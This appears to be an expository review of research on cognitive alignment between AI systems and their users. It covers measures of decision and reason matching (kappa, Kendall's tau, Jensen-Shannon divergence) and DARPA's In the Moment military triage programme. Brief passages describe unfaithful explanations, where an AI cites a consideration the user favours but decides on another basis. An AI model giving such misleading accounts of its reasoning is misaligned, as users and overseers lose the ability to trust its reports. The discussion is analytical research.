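# How closely an AI's reasoning must match a user's before the user trusts it and delegates to it

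## What does it mean for an AI to reason as its user does?

Cognitive alignment is the degree to which an AI reaches decisions by reasoning as its user does, or in a way the user would endorse. It matters most for decisions on which competent people disagree and no answer key exists, such as which casualty to treat first or which patient should get a donated kidney. Users can't simply check afterwards whether the AI made the right decision, so they may want assurance that it decides as they would before they trust it. How closely the AI's reasoning must match the user's is an open question.

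An AI and its user can make the same choice for different reasons. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage scenario in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft. The thief's injuries are worse, and someone must decide whom to treat first. A language model with no special instructions chose the thief and cited the severity of the injuries. A medic might also treat the thief first, but do so because she had already begun when she noticed the second casualty and she doesn't leave a patient half treated.

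The medic and the model show decision alignment, meaning that the AI chooses the option the user favours, whatever its reasons. The medic can infer little from this about what the model will choose in the next case. If the second casualty's injuries became the more severe, a model that really decides by severity would switch patients, while the medic would stay with the first.

Reason alignment means that the AI justifies its choice by considerations the user also thinks are important, whatever it chooses. It is missing here if the medic cares much more about finishing a treatment than about comparing injuries. It can also be present when the AI and the user reach different decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who puts family first and leans towards refusing a promotion. An AI adviser recommends accepting it because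 the extra money is how the parent will care for the children. The parent may reject this advice while still recognising care for the children as an important reason.

Researchers on triage mostly work with something else again, the decision-making attribute: a measurable tendency that makes equally competent people decide differently. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, picked six from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts:

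- protocol focus, which means keeping to the rule even where the circumstances suggest an exception
- fairness, or valuing no patient more for group membership, identity or past actions
- risk aversion, a preference for outcomes that vary less, even at some cost to the expected result
- continuing care, the tendency to stay with the current patient
- moral desert, which favours patients with more moral merit
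- utilitarianism, the priority on the best total outcome for the group, even if that means withholding care from someone unlikely to benefit

The imagined medic is high on continuing care. When Ravichandran and colleagues instructed the same model to be high on moral desert, it treated the person who had tried to stop the thief. An attribute describes a pattern over many cases, so a match on attributes is better evidence of how the model will treat the next casualty than one shared decision is. But the match is still inferred from choices. In Hu and colleagues' scenarios, each answer has a label such as "high risk aversion", and a model counts as matching if it picks the answer with the right label, whatever its reasoning.

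### Facts, weights, rules and values

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, used a six-item scale on which people rate an adviser from "thinks like me" to "thinks unlike me", and separately from "acts as I would" to "acts against me". People can give these ratings without saying how the adviser is like them, and the likeness could be of several kinds.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the US public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which facts about a patient should count, chose one patient from each of three pairs, and explained their choices.

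Participants disagreed about which facts should count. Many wanted to consider a patient's dependents, since the transplant would then help more people, while others thought this was unfair to people without children or medically irrelevant. Even when they agreed that a fact should count, they gave it different weights and so ranked the considerations differently. One participant worried about this kind of difference with an AI: "what they might think should be ranked as priority, I may not."

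Participants also differed in the values that made a fact matter to them. Most considered time on the waiting list, but some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some thought that whoever had waited longest should go first. Two people could give waiting time the same weight and still disagree about a patient who has waited six years in fairly good health.

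That leaves the rule that combines the facts, which is the hardest of these to see from outside. Software that learns from people's choices commonly assumes a weighted sum. Each patient gets a score

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

where the $x$'s are the facts and the $w$'s their weights, and the higher score wins. Half of the interviewees did something this formula can't express, such as applying a threshold. Three treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter, none or any. Four counted waiting time only once it reached the range of five to ten years, which the interviewers had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis.

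Suppose a committee member gives a patient three points for having dependents, however many, and one point for each year of waiting.

- She prefers one dependent and four years (7 points) to no dependents and six years (6 points).
- She prefers one dependent and five years (8 points) to four dependents and four years (7 points).

No weighted sum in which a year still counts one point and each dependent counts $w$ can reproduce both of her choices. Her first choice requires $w + 4 > 6$, so $w > 2$, while her second requires $w + 5 > 4w + 4$, so $w < 1/3$. Such a sum might still agree with her on nearly every pair in a sample where few patients have more than one dependent, and then go wrong on patients with large families.

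Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a two-stage model to deal with this. In the first stage, the decision-maker edits each fact by dropping it, leaving it unchanged, reducing it to whether it passes a threshold, or giving each additional unit less weight. How they edit one fact may depend on another. In the second stage, they use a rule to combine the edited facts. The committee member turns the number of dependents into yes or no, leaves the years unchanged, and adds the results. Somebody else might count how many facts favour each patient, ignoring by how much. A neural network could learn to reproduce either method, but Cousins and colleagues point out that it would not reveal what part the method plays in the decision. The user would get the decisions she wanted but could not tell whether her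 rule had produced them.

In *Position*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note that "how I think" can be described at any level from neural activity up to values and social structures, and that cognitive scientists have never agreed on the right one. They suggest aiming for a match at the conscious level, which covers the considerations a person knowingly weighs in a specific decision. Even at that level, they expect users to differ. For example, a radiologist may care which details of an image the AI used, and an internist which test results.

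### Actual and endorsed reasoning

A user often has no single, fixed way of reasoning. The same position paper describes a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but whose choices give far more weight to degrees from elite universities. An AI that learned from those choices would pick up that preference and could score perfectly on decision alignment with her record, while one that followed her stated principle would repeatedly contradict her decisions. Keswani and colleagues favour following the principle, because they think people will delegate only to a system that reflects reasoning they endorse. They describe this as the way a physician would decide when calm and rested, or the way a user would reason given enough time and information.

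Modeling an AI on the reasoning its user endorses is attractive, but that reasoning is harder to identify than the user's choices, which leave a record. It has to come largely from what people report about themselves, and they can be mistaken or undecided. In the kidney interviews, four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the conversation and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. A claim that an AI "reasons like its user" is therefore incomplete until it specifies whether the AI was modeled on the user's habits or on the user's considered view of how to decide.

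### What an explanation reveals

A user can't watch an AI reason and mostly has to rely on its explanations. In the terminology Keswani and colleagues adopt in their interview study, interpretability research concerns models whose decision process a person can follow and evaluate directly, such as a short list of rules. Explainability research concerns ways to explain a decision after the fact, typically for models too complex to follow. A faithful explanation describes the process that actually produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still be clear, sensible and agreeable to the user.

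To align a model with high fairness, for example, the triage software of Hu and colleagues ran it ten times on each scenario, five times with instructions to be high on fairness and five times with instructions to be low. Answers from the first set counted as votes for an option, and answers from the second set counted against it. The software then took the winning option and attached one written chain of reasoning, drawn at random from those that had reached the same answer. A medic who reads that text learns how one run arrived at the option, but the text need not mention the weighted vote that decided it.

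Reason alignment concerns the justification an AI gives for a decision, whereas cognitive alignment concerns how it makes the decision. The first is evidence of the second only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the AI's actual reasons. An AI might cite the consideration the medic favours but decide on some other basis, and the medic could not tell from the text alone.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

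Studies test whether matching a user's reasoning is useful, but they measure different things under similar names. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the AI does, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is acting on an AI's advice while keeping the final decision. Delegation is handing the decision to the AI.

Ratings of trust are a poor guide to reliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether university students would graduate or drop out, with predictions from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants' trust ratings correlated only weakly with how often they went along with the AI (r = .25, or about 6% of shared variation). This is partly because people whose own first guess matches the AI's prediction will often agree with it whether or not they trust it. An AI that reasons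 like its user should produce many such matches, so a high rate of agreement with it is weak evidence that the user trusts it.

People may also like an AI's advice without being willing to let it act for them. Park and colleagues asked 121 people which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use in a set of imagined tasks, from answering an apology to screening job candidates. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices when they would consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf in the same tasks. They rejected all three in 27% of choices when the adviser would draft messages they could still edit, but those choices involved different situations.

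The idea that similarity produces trust comes from research on how the public judges technological risks. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, proposed that people trust those who share their salient values, roughly the values that seem to matter in the situation. Their survey of Zürich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener fitted the proposal well. By social trust they meant a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, medicine or public safety, which is closer to delegation than to taking advice. Surveys provide little evidence about causes, a limitation that Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, acknowledged in most work in the field, but an experiment by Twyman and colleagues also supports the idea. They gave 152 students risk estimates from two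 advisers, one of whom had supposedly answered five questions about values exactly as the student had, while the other had given the opposite answers. Students rated the like-minded adviser more favourably and gave that adviser's estimates more weight, and the adviser's past accuracy had a separate effect. However, Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024), in *Are we on the same page?*, found that people trusted Dutch energy institutions more when they expected the institutions to be less egoistic than they were themselves, which seems to reflect a wish for values they endorse more than for values identical to their own. The evidence on AI is newer, and *I Don't Know* (2026) claims only that experiments "hint" at a benefit from similar values.

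### How much is enough?

In their ICML position paper, Keswani and colleagues argue that cognitive alignment makes an AI easier to understand and makes users more willing to trust it and delegate to it. In a small survey included in the paper, many people said they wanted such an AI. Keswani and colleagues also ask how closely an AI must reflect a user's reasoning, or the reasoning the user desires, to secure those benefits, but they give no figure. They expect people to tolerate some differences, such as a slightly different order among the top priorities, and to refuse others outright. They call these soft and hard constraints.

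The answer may not be the same for all three benefits. A medic might easily follow an AI's reasoning because it considers the same facts she does, trust it somewhat less because it weighs them differently, and refuse to let it choose her patients because of a single rule she finds unacceptable. Asking how closely the reasoning must match also assumes a scale on which an AI can be nearer to one person's reasoning than to another's, and each level of reasoning would need a different scale.

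## How can the match between a person and an AI be measured?

The quickest way to find out how closely an AI's reasoning matches a person's is to ask the person, with a rating scale like the one Twyman and colleagues used for human advisers. Such a scale captures only perceived similarity. A medic who has read three of an AI's decisions can only guess how it reached them, and she may rate it as similar to her simply because she approves of the decisions. These ratings are useful for studying trust, since people act on what they perceive, but engineers who want to tune an AI to a particular medic need a measure that doesn't depend on her impression of it.

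### Shared decisions

One such measure is the share of cases in which the person and the AI choose the same option. It is easy to calculate, but the percentage means little until we know what chance would produce. With two options per case, a coin flip agrees with anyone half the time. Chance agreement rises further when both parties have a favourite answer. Suppose a medic and an AI each treat the worst injured first in 90% of cases, and their exceptions have nothing to do with each other. They will still agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, from the agreement observed, $p_o$:

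$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is zero here, despite the 82%. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which tunes language models to several attributes at once, compares against random choice for the same reason. Averaged over the targets, untuned models matched about as well as random choice did.

How closely an AI appears to match a person depends heavily on the test cases. Almost any AI will agree with a medic about whom to treat first when one patient is dying and the other has a sprained ankle, so nearly every AI will score high on a test full of such cases.

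The biggest weakness of counting matching decisions is that, as in the case of the injured thief, a person and an AI can make the same decision for different reasons. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an army medic must choose between treating a soldier from her own unit and treating a wounded enemy. The paper's software uses a language model to estimate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each choice expresses "ingroup bias", and then picks the choice whose estimate is nearest to a target. If the target is 90 and the estimates are 100 for the soldier and 0 for the enemy, it treats the soldier. A medic who treats him out of loyalty to her unit would count as a perfect match, although the software chose him only by comparing numbers.

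*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) contains a formal version of the problem. It assumes a robot that picks whatever scores best under its reward function, a formula that adds up weighted features of a situation. The robot counts as exactly aligned with a person, in a given environment, if every course of action that is best by the robot's function $R'$ is also best by the person's function $R$:

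$$OPT(R') \subseteq OPT(R)$$

The robot may rate several courses of action as equally good, including some that the person would reject, so checking that the person's own best course is among the robot's best isn't enough. An AI that gives two casualties equal priority could pick the medic's choice throughout a test and the other casualty the next day. Even exact alignment holds only for a given environment, because two functions with different weights can lead to the same actions in one environment and different actions in another.

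### Orders of priority

A comparison of priorities gets a little closer to the reasons. The person ranks the considerations that enter a decision, researchers obtain a ranking for the AI, for instance from the weights in its formula, and Kendall's tau measures how well the two agree. It looks at every pair of considerations and asks whether both rankings put the same one first. With $n$ considerations and no ties,

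$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and 0 means that as many pairs agree as disagree.

Suppose a medic ranks severity of injury first, then the chance of survival, then finishing the current treatment, then her own safety. An AI has the same list with the first two swapped. The two lists put five of the six pairs of factors in the same order, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. An AI that swapped the last two would also get 0.67, although a swap at the top may well change more of its decisions.

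Tau doesn't measure the size of the weights. It can still be 1 if severity counts slightly more than survival for the medic but ten times as much as survival for the AI. It also doesn't capture thresholds, such as waiting time that matters only after five years, or considerations that neither ranking includes. When people and language models list their priorities on request, the rankings are self-reports and may be unreliable.

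People may find it easier to rank outcomes than to rank considerations. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure based on ranking outcomes for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by collecting rewards. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares an expert's ranking of possible courses of behaviour with the ranking that a reward function implies. The expert doesn't have to state any weights, and the measure doesn't require knowing the "true" reward function, as some earlier measures did. However, it again compares verdicts, and two reward functions can produce the same ranking for different reasons.

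### Distributions of answers

People don't apply a priority the same way every time. A medic who usually tries to save the most lives will sometimes stay with the worst injured, and averaging her decisions hides that variation. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who always answers 3 has the same average as someone who alternates between 1 and 5. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites this problem as its reason for using Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares whole distributions of answers. The paper compares two distributions from the same model, one from its ratings of actions on a scale and the other from its open-ended responses to those actions.

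To calculate JSD, take the share of each answer for the person, $p_i$, and for the AI, $q_i$. Average the two to get $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$. Then measure how far each set of shares lies from the average, and take the mean of the two results:

$$JSD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

With logarithms in base 2, identical distributions give 0 and distributions with no answer in common give 1.

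Imagine a set of probes, each with the same three options: treat the worst injured, treat the patient likeliest to survive, or divide the time between them. The medic's answers split 60%, 30% and 10%, and the AI's split 50%, 30% and 20%. The averages are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The middle option contributes nothing, since the shares are equal. The medic's sum is

$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.55} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.15} \approx 0.017$$

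and the AI's is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.55} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.15} \approx 0.014$$

so JSD is about 0.016, which is very close.

Suppose a second AI has the medic's profile reversed, with 10%, 30% and 60%. It most often chooses the option she chooses least. The JSD is only about 0.29, and subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.71, which looks like a fairly good match to someone who hasn't seen the calculation.

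The conversion also depends on convention, so the same two AIs get quite different scores under different conventions. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) takes the square root of JSD because the root, unlike JSD itself, behaves like an ordinary distance (going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly). Others use natural logarithms, which shrink every value by about 30%.

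| Score | Similar AI | Reversed AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − JSD, base 2 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 1 − JSD, natural logarithm | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 − √JSD, base 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

A rule that accepts any AI scoring above 0.7 would accept the reversed one under the first two formulas and reject it under the third. A raw score therefore can't serve as a threshold without points of comparison, such as the score of an AI that answers at random or of the same medic tested twice.

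JSD also doesn't measure whether two decision-makers agree on individual cases, because it compares only the overall share of each answer. Suppose a medic and an AI each judge the same ten cases. The medic chooses the worst injured in cases 1 to 6 and the likeliest survivor in cases 7 to 10. The AI chooses the likeliest survivor in cases 1 to 4 and the worst injured in cases 5 to 10. Both split 60–40, so JSD is zero, a perfect match, even though they agree on only two of the ten cases.

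### How DARPA's programme computes its score

Much of the work on alignment scores comes from a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme on handing triage decisions to software. DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment* (2022), defines the alignment score as a comparison between the tested decision-maker's answers and a reference distribution describing the attributes of one or more trusted humans. The score runs "notionally" from 0 to 1, but DARPA left the formula to the research teams and allowed them to propose another range.

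*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) uses JSD. It reports scores with an upper bound of 1 but gives neither the formula that turns JSD into a score nor the base of the logarithm, so the scores might follow any row of the table above or some other rule.

Other work in the programme doesn't use JSD. Adams and colleagues take the average attribute value of the answers the AI chose, compare it with the target, and subtract the gap from 1. They report that tuning improved the average score on this measure by 31% over an untuned model. The measure is simple and easy to interpret, but because it uses an average, an AI that alternates between the two extremes perfectly matches a target in the middle. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, presents later results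 but describes the score only as the relationship between a person's decisions and the AI's. A 0.7 in one of these sources may therefore not mean the same as a 0.7 in another.

Averages are even more misleading for groups. If half of a pool of trusted medics score near 10 on an attribute and half near 90, an AI that scores 50 matches the average but resembles none of them. DARPA asked the teams to specify how their scores would handle a reference distribution with more than one peak.

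### Building a profile from a few answers

In a small internal trial, Cohn and colleagues gave some AI systems a single number as the target for an attribute and gave others a distribution. With single numbers, the alignment scores clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for decisions that the team had designed to match the target ideally. This is probably because a person's answers vary, so even a perfect imitation of the person overlaps only a little with a single value. Distributions produced a wider range of scores, and the team used them from then on.

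They built the distributions with kernel density estimates. Each of a medic's answers has a score on the attribute. The method places a small smooth bump over each score and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the scores of her $n$ answers, $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ is its width. The resulting curve is higher where more of her scores fall.

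JSD needs this kind of smoothing when scores are continuous. If all of a medic's answers scored 60 and all of an AI's scored 62, they would share no values and JSD would be 1, the same as for complete opposites. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* treats this sensitivity as an advantage because its aim is to tell groups apart, but the same sensitivity is a fault in a measure of resemblance. Smoothing each score into a bump a few points wide makes 60 and 62 overlap. However, very wide bumps make everyone look alike, and when there are few answers, the width can affect the result as much as the answers do.

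Preliminary analyses by Cohn and colleagues suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. They used fewer and hoped that kernel density estimates would compensate. Their next study, with 32 medics, nurses, emergency physicians and paramedics, used about 12 probes per attribute. The alignment scores did not significantly predict trust, and the team concluded that 12 probes were too few for a detailed profile.

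Sampling error also limits what a small number of probes can measure. If a medic would choose to save the most lives in 60% of hard cases, the standard error of her estimated rate after 12 yes-or-no probes is about 14 percentage points. That makes it hard to distinguish her from someone who would do so half or three-quarters of the time. After 40 probes, the standard error is about 8 points, but 40 probes for each of four attributes makes 160 questions. DARPA's call capped the total at "hundreds of questions" for a whole domain, but it also aimed for systems that service members might some day tune in the field.

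Cohn and colleagues cut the next study to six probes per scenario. To learn more from each probe, they showed a standard estimate of injury severity with every patient, so that participants could see what they were trading off. They still thought they were measuring one of the two attributes poorly, the one concerning patients' quality of life after treatment, and they suspected that their scoring method was the cause. Until then, experts had assigned each answer a fixed value on the attribute, so the profile depended on the experts' judgment of what an answer reveals.

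To fix this, the researchers calibrate the probes against a reference population. A larger group of people first answers simple trade-off questions, which show each person's value on the attribute, and then answers the realistic triage probes. The researchers use these answers to estimate how likely a person with a given attribute value is to choose each option in each probe. When a new person or an AI answers the same probes, the researchers infer the profile that best fits all the answers.

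Suppose 80% of people who care strongly about saving the most lives choose a certain option on one probe, compared with 30% of those who don't. Choosing that option is then good evidence that a new person shares that value. If the figures on another probe are 55% and 45%, the choice reveals almost nothing, even if an expert considered it a textbook case of saving the most lives. Fixed scoring would give the two answers equal weight, whereas calibration gives more weight to the informative one, so a short test can rely on a few such probes. However, the results depend on the reference population, and civilians might choose an option for different reasons than combat medics do.

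When Cohn and colleagues recalculated the scores from the six-probe study this way, the scores predicted trust for both attributes instead of only one. But they developed the method after seeing that study's results and tested it on the same data, so the improvement needs to be confirmed with new participants.

A probe is a short written question, and people might behave differently in an emergency. To check this, McVay and colleagues placed participants in an open-ended triage exercise in virtual reality. They report that the attribute assessments predicted participants' behaviour, including the order in which they treated patients and their decisions about evacuation. They also report that tuning an AI changed its alignment by more than human attribute scores vary. Measuring the gap between two AIs against the differences among people makes a score easier to interpret than its position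 between 0 and 1 does.

### Measuring what comes before the choice

All of these scores are calculated from people's answers. Psychologists who study decisions also use process tracing, recording what a person does while reaching an answer. In a common set-up, each fact about each option is hidden in a closed box on a screen. Participants open the boxes they want to read, and the software logs which they open, in what order and for how long. Eye trackers collect similar data without the boxes, and some researchers ask people to think aloud.

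The order in which a person reads information can reveal how they decide. A medic who reads everything about one casualty before moving to the next is probably forming an overall judgment of each. A medic who checks the severity of every casualty's injuries and then stops has probably decided by severity alone. Researchers often summarise the reading order as a score from −1 to 1. They count the moves between facts about the same casualty, subtract the moves between casualties on the same fact, and divide by the total. Two medics who choose the same casualty can score at opposite ends of the scale. If a medic never opened the box with the casualties' ranks, rank can't have influenced her choice.

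However, people can read a fact without giving it weight. A medic, for example, may notice a uniform and deliberately disregard it. The method is also hard to apply to an AI. A language model usually receives the whole case as one text, so researchers have no sequence of boxes to log unless the designers make the model request each fact. Researchers can change one fact at a time and see whether the choice changes, which shows what the decision depends on but not how the model combined the facts. They could also read the model's account of its reasoning, but Keswani and colleagues object that such accounts often can't be verified, which in their view prevents a proper comparison with human reasoning.

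Another approach compares how a person and an AI represent cases before either makes a decision. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) has each rate how similar every pair of items is. The distance between the two sets of ratings indicates how differently they represent the items. In simulations and in experiments with human data, AI agents with more human-like representations did better on measures such as the number of immoral actions they took while learning. In triage, such ratings might show that a medic treats two casualties with the same wound as nearly identical while an AI separates them by nationality. A medic and an AI with matching ratings could still disagree about whom to treat.

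Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, turn the comparison around and measure how well a person understands the AI's priorities. They consider an AI whose reward function is a weighted sum of features, and propose four tests:

- The person describes in their own words which factors the AI uses and how important each is.
- The person picks the factors from a list that includes some the AI doesn't use, and assigns them weights.
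- The person looks at several courses of action and says which the AI would prefer. The score is the share of correct answers.
- The person demonstrates what they think is the best course for the AI. If the best possible course earns 10 points under the AI's function and theirs earns 8, they score 0.8.

For the first two tests, the score is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of different items across both lists. Suppose the AI ranks severity above survival above distance. Its list has six items, the three factors and the three comparisons between them. A medic believes the AI ranks severity above survival above age, which also makes six items. The two lists share two factors and one comparison, and they contain nine different items in total, so her score is 3/9, or about 0.33.

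Sanneman and Shah suggest adding the four scores, each with a maximum of 1. The total can hide large differences in what people understand. Someone who knows every weight but can't predict any action would get 2 out of 4, as would someone who predicts every action without knowing any of the weights. The second person is like a user who sees only an AI's decisions, and the separate scores would show this. Sanneman and Shah proposed the tests in 2021 but had not yet run an experiment. They later examined the validity of such measures in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023).

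A medic could get full marks on all four tests for an AI whose priorities she rejects, because the tests measure how well she understands the AI rather than how much she resembles it. But if she lists her own factors and comparisons instead of her beliefs about the AI's, the overlap formula measures how far the two share considerations and rank them alike, independently of any decision. Like tau, the formula can't capture a threshold.

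## Do medics trust and delegate to an AI that decides as they would?

DARPA paid for much of the work on alignment scores because it wanted to know whether medics would delegate triage decisions more readily to an AI tuned to decide as they do. It announced the programme, In the Moment, in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), and planned three and a half years of research. Since then, researchers have tested the idea on military medics and other emergency staff in the United States, and a British defence laboratory has run its own trials.

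### Why DARPA chose triage

Matt Turek, who managed the programme at its launch, called a decision difficult if trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values all affect the choice. Battlefield triage often fits this description. Two experienced medics can see the same casualties and treat them in a different order without either making a mistake.

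Developers usually test an AI by comparing its answers with answers that people agree are correct, which isn't possible here. Turek said that road signs and traffic rules stay the same, so engineers can write fixed values for different risks into the simulation that trains a self-driving car. He didn't think fixed values would work for the military, because combat changes quickly and so does what a commander wants.

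DARPA took its alternative from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers have no true outline to check a program's outline against. They collect outlines from many experts and check whether the program's outline falls within their range. DARPA proposed doing the same with decisions by putting trusted people through hard scenarios, recording how their attributes vary, and seeing where the AI falls relative to them.

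An AI whose decisions fall within the range of experts' decisions may still decide quite differently from the medic who works with it. On its current programme page, DARPA asks whether an AI's alignment with a particular person affects that person's willingness to delegate to it.

Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as the willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. His programme looks at personal characteristics such as risk tolerance, rule following, expertise and values, whereas AI researchers often treat a low error rate as the reason to trust a system. In the trials, researchers ask about trust and delegation separately.

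DARPA also split the work among several teams, listed in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure people's attributes, Kitware and Parallax build the AI systems, and CACI runs the evaluation. This removes one source of bias, because the companies that build the AI don't grade it. The separation isn't complete, since Cohn and several of his co-authors work for Soar Technology and analysed the early trials with a measure they had designed.

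### The attributes

The researchers have changed their list of attributes several times. Cohn and colleagues started with ten people, some of them medical professionals, and three attributes chosen with help from a retired army surgeon: willingness to deny or withdraw care, priority on quality of life, and priority on the mission. The participants' answers formed visible clusters, and the team concluded that people have distinct decision-making styles. Ten people are too few to establish that, but the result justified a larger study.

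The US trials that compared alignment with trust used six attributes between them:

| Attribute | What someone high on it tends to do |
|---|---|
| Lives saved | Treat several moderately injured patients before one severely injured patient, if more will survive |
| Quality of life | Favour patients who are likely to function well after treatment |
| Merit focus | Favour patients who are less to blame for what happened |
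| Affiliation focus | Favour patients from the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | Put her own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones |

Cohn and colleagues tested the first two with medics, and McVay and colleagues tested the other four.

Cohn and colleagues assume that an attribute stays fixed even when behaviour changes. For example, a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible may first treat the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the critical ones once enough lives are safe, and the researchers would say her priority hasn't changed. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that her answers depend on the stage of the incident at which they test her, and a short set of probes may cover only one stage.

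Some of these attributes can also conflict with a medic's duties. Adams and colleagues illustrate loyalty to one's own unit with a scenario in which the rules of engagement require the medic to treat American and other casualties neutrally. An AI tuned to a medic with strong loyalty to her unit would break that rule, as she would. Cohn and colleagues warn that the quality-of-life attribute could similarly lead an AI to neglect patients with severe disabilities. They recommend personalising an AI only within the limits of medical doctrine.

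### How engineers tune an AI to a medic

Turek considered methods that rely mainly on training data brittle, so he expected triage to need other methods. A medic also couldn't supply thousands of past decisions. The teams have therefore looked for ways to tune a system from a short profile.

One way is to instruct a language model. The team that supplied Cohn and colleagues' AI systems made two versions of a model for each attribute, one high on the attribute and one low. They gave each version different instructions and example cases, and let both look up official triage guidance. They then checked the models' answers against the distribution of people's answers.

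Adams and colleagues built software that has a language model rate each option on an attribute, then picks the option whose rating is nearest to a target. To tune it to a medic, the engineers use her score as the target and give the model a definition of the attribute and a few worked examples. In one scenario, a patient who set off a bomb is bleeding massively from an abdominal wound, and one of his victims is bleeding moderately from the arm. An untuned model chooses the bomber because his wound is more urgent. If the medic puts a lot of weight on blame, the tuned software chooses the victim.

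With several attributes, the software has to combine several ratings, and some attributes may be irrelevant to the case. For example, a medic's score for personal safety shouldn't affect a decision in a secure hospital tent. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the company has added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the scenario.

In *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, Molineaux, Weber and colleagues instead used case-based reasoning, in which the software retrieves earlier decisions and adapts them. Cohn and colleagues write that the system stores each decision with the clinical details and the decision-maker's profile. For a new patient, it searches for cases where the clinical details are similar and the decision-maker's profile resembles the medic's. It also simulates how the patient's condition may develop and adjusts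 its selection of cases accordingly.

The tuning works reasonably well by the programme's own measure. McVay and colleagues report that the aligned AI scored significantly closer to its target than the baseline did on each of the four attributes. It also did so for several pairs of attributes and for targets from real participants that combined all four. The advantage held across different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

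### How medics judge unlabelled decision-makers

DARPA planned from the start to show triage professionals the decisions of an aligned AI, a baseline AI and a human professional without saying who made which, and to ask whom they would delegate to.

Cohn and colleagues followed this plan closely. Participants first answered probes that measured their own attributes. They then saw how an anonymous decision-maker had handled triage scenarios, but didn't see its alignment score or any explanation. They rated how much they trusted the decision-maker and how willing they would be to delegate similar decisions to it.

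Hiding the labels is useful because some medics distrust any machine and others trust machines too readily, and either attitude could obscure the effect of alignment. But a medic may change her rating of an anonymous colleague when she learns that the colleague is software, and we can't measure that change from ratings given without labels. Neither Cohn and colleagues nor McVay and colleagues report separate ratings for a human decision-maker, so we can't use their results to compare an aligned AI with a trusted colleague.

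### The dry run and the next study

Cohn and colleagues called their first trial a dry run. In that trial, alignment didn't significantly predict trust, either for lives saved or for quality of life. The 32 participants worked through scenarios in text and in virtual reality, and the AI systems followed 14 to 16 different targets.

A null result from 32 people is weak evidence that alignment makes no difference. If the true correlation between alignment and trust is .22, the value McVay and colleagues later found, a study with 32 independent observations would detect it less than a quarter of the time. The dry run had a better chance because each participant rated more than one decision-maker, but it could still easily have missed a small effect.

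The team thought the trial showed no effect because it used too few probes, the AI systems had trained on too narrow a range of situations, and participants often couldn't see clearly how to apply their usual strategy to a scenario. These explanations are plausible, but the team proposed them after seeing the result, and the data fit equally well with medics not caring much about a match on these two attributes.

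For the next study, Cohn and colleagues cut the probes, added the estimates of injury severity, and showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected. The last change probably helped a lot, because a medic learns little from knowing that a colleague treated patient A first unless she also knows who else was waiting.

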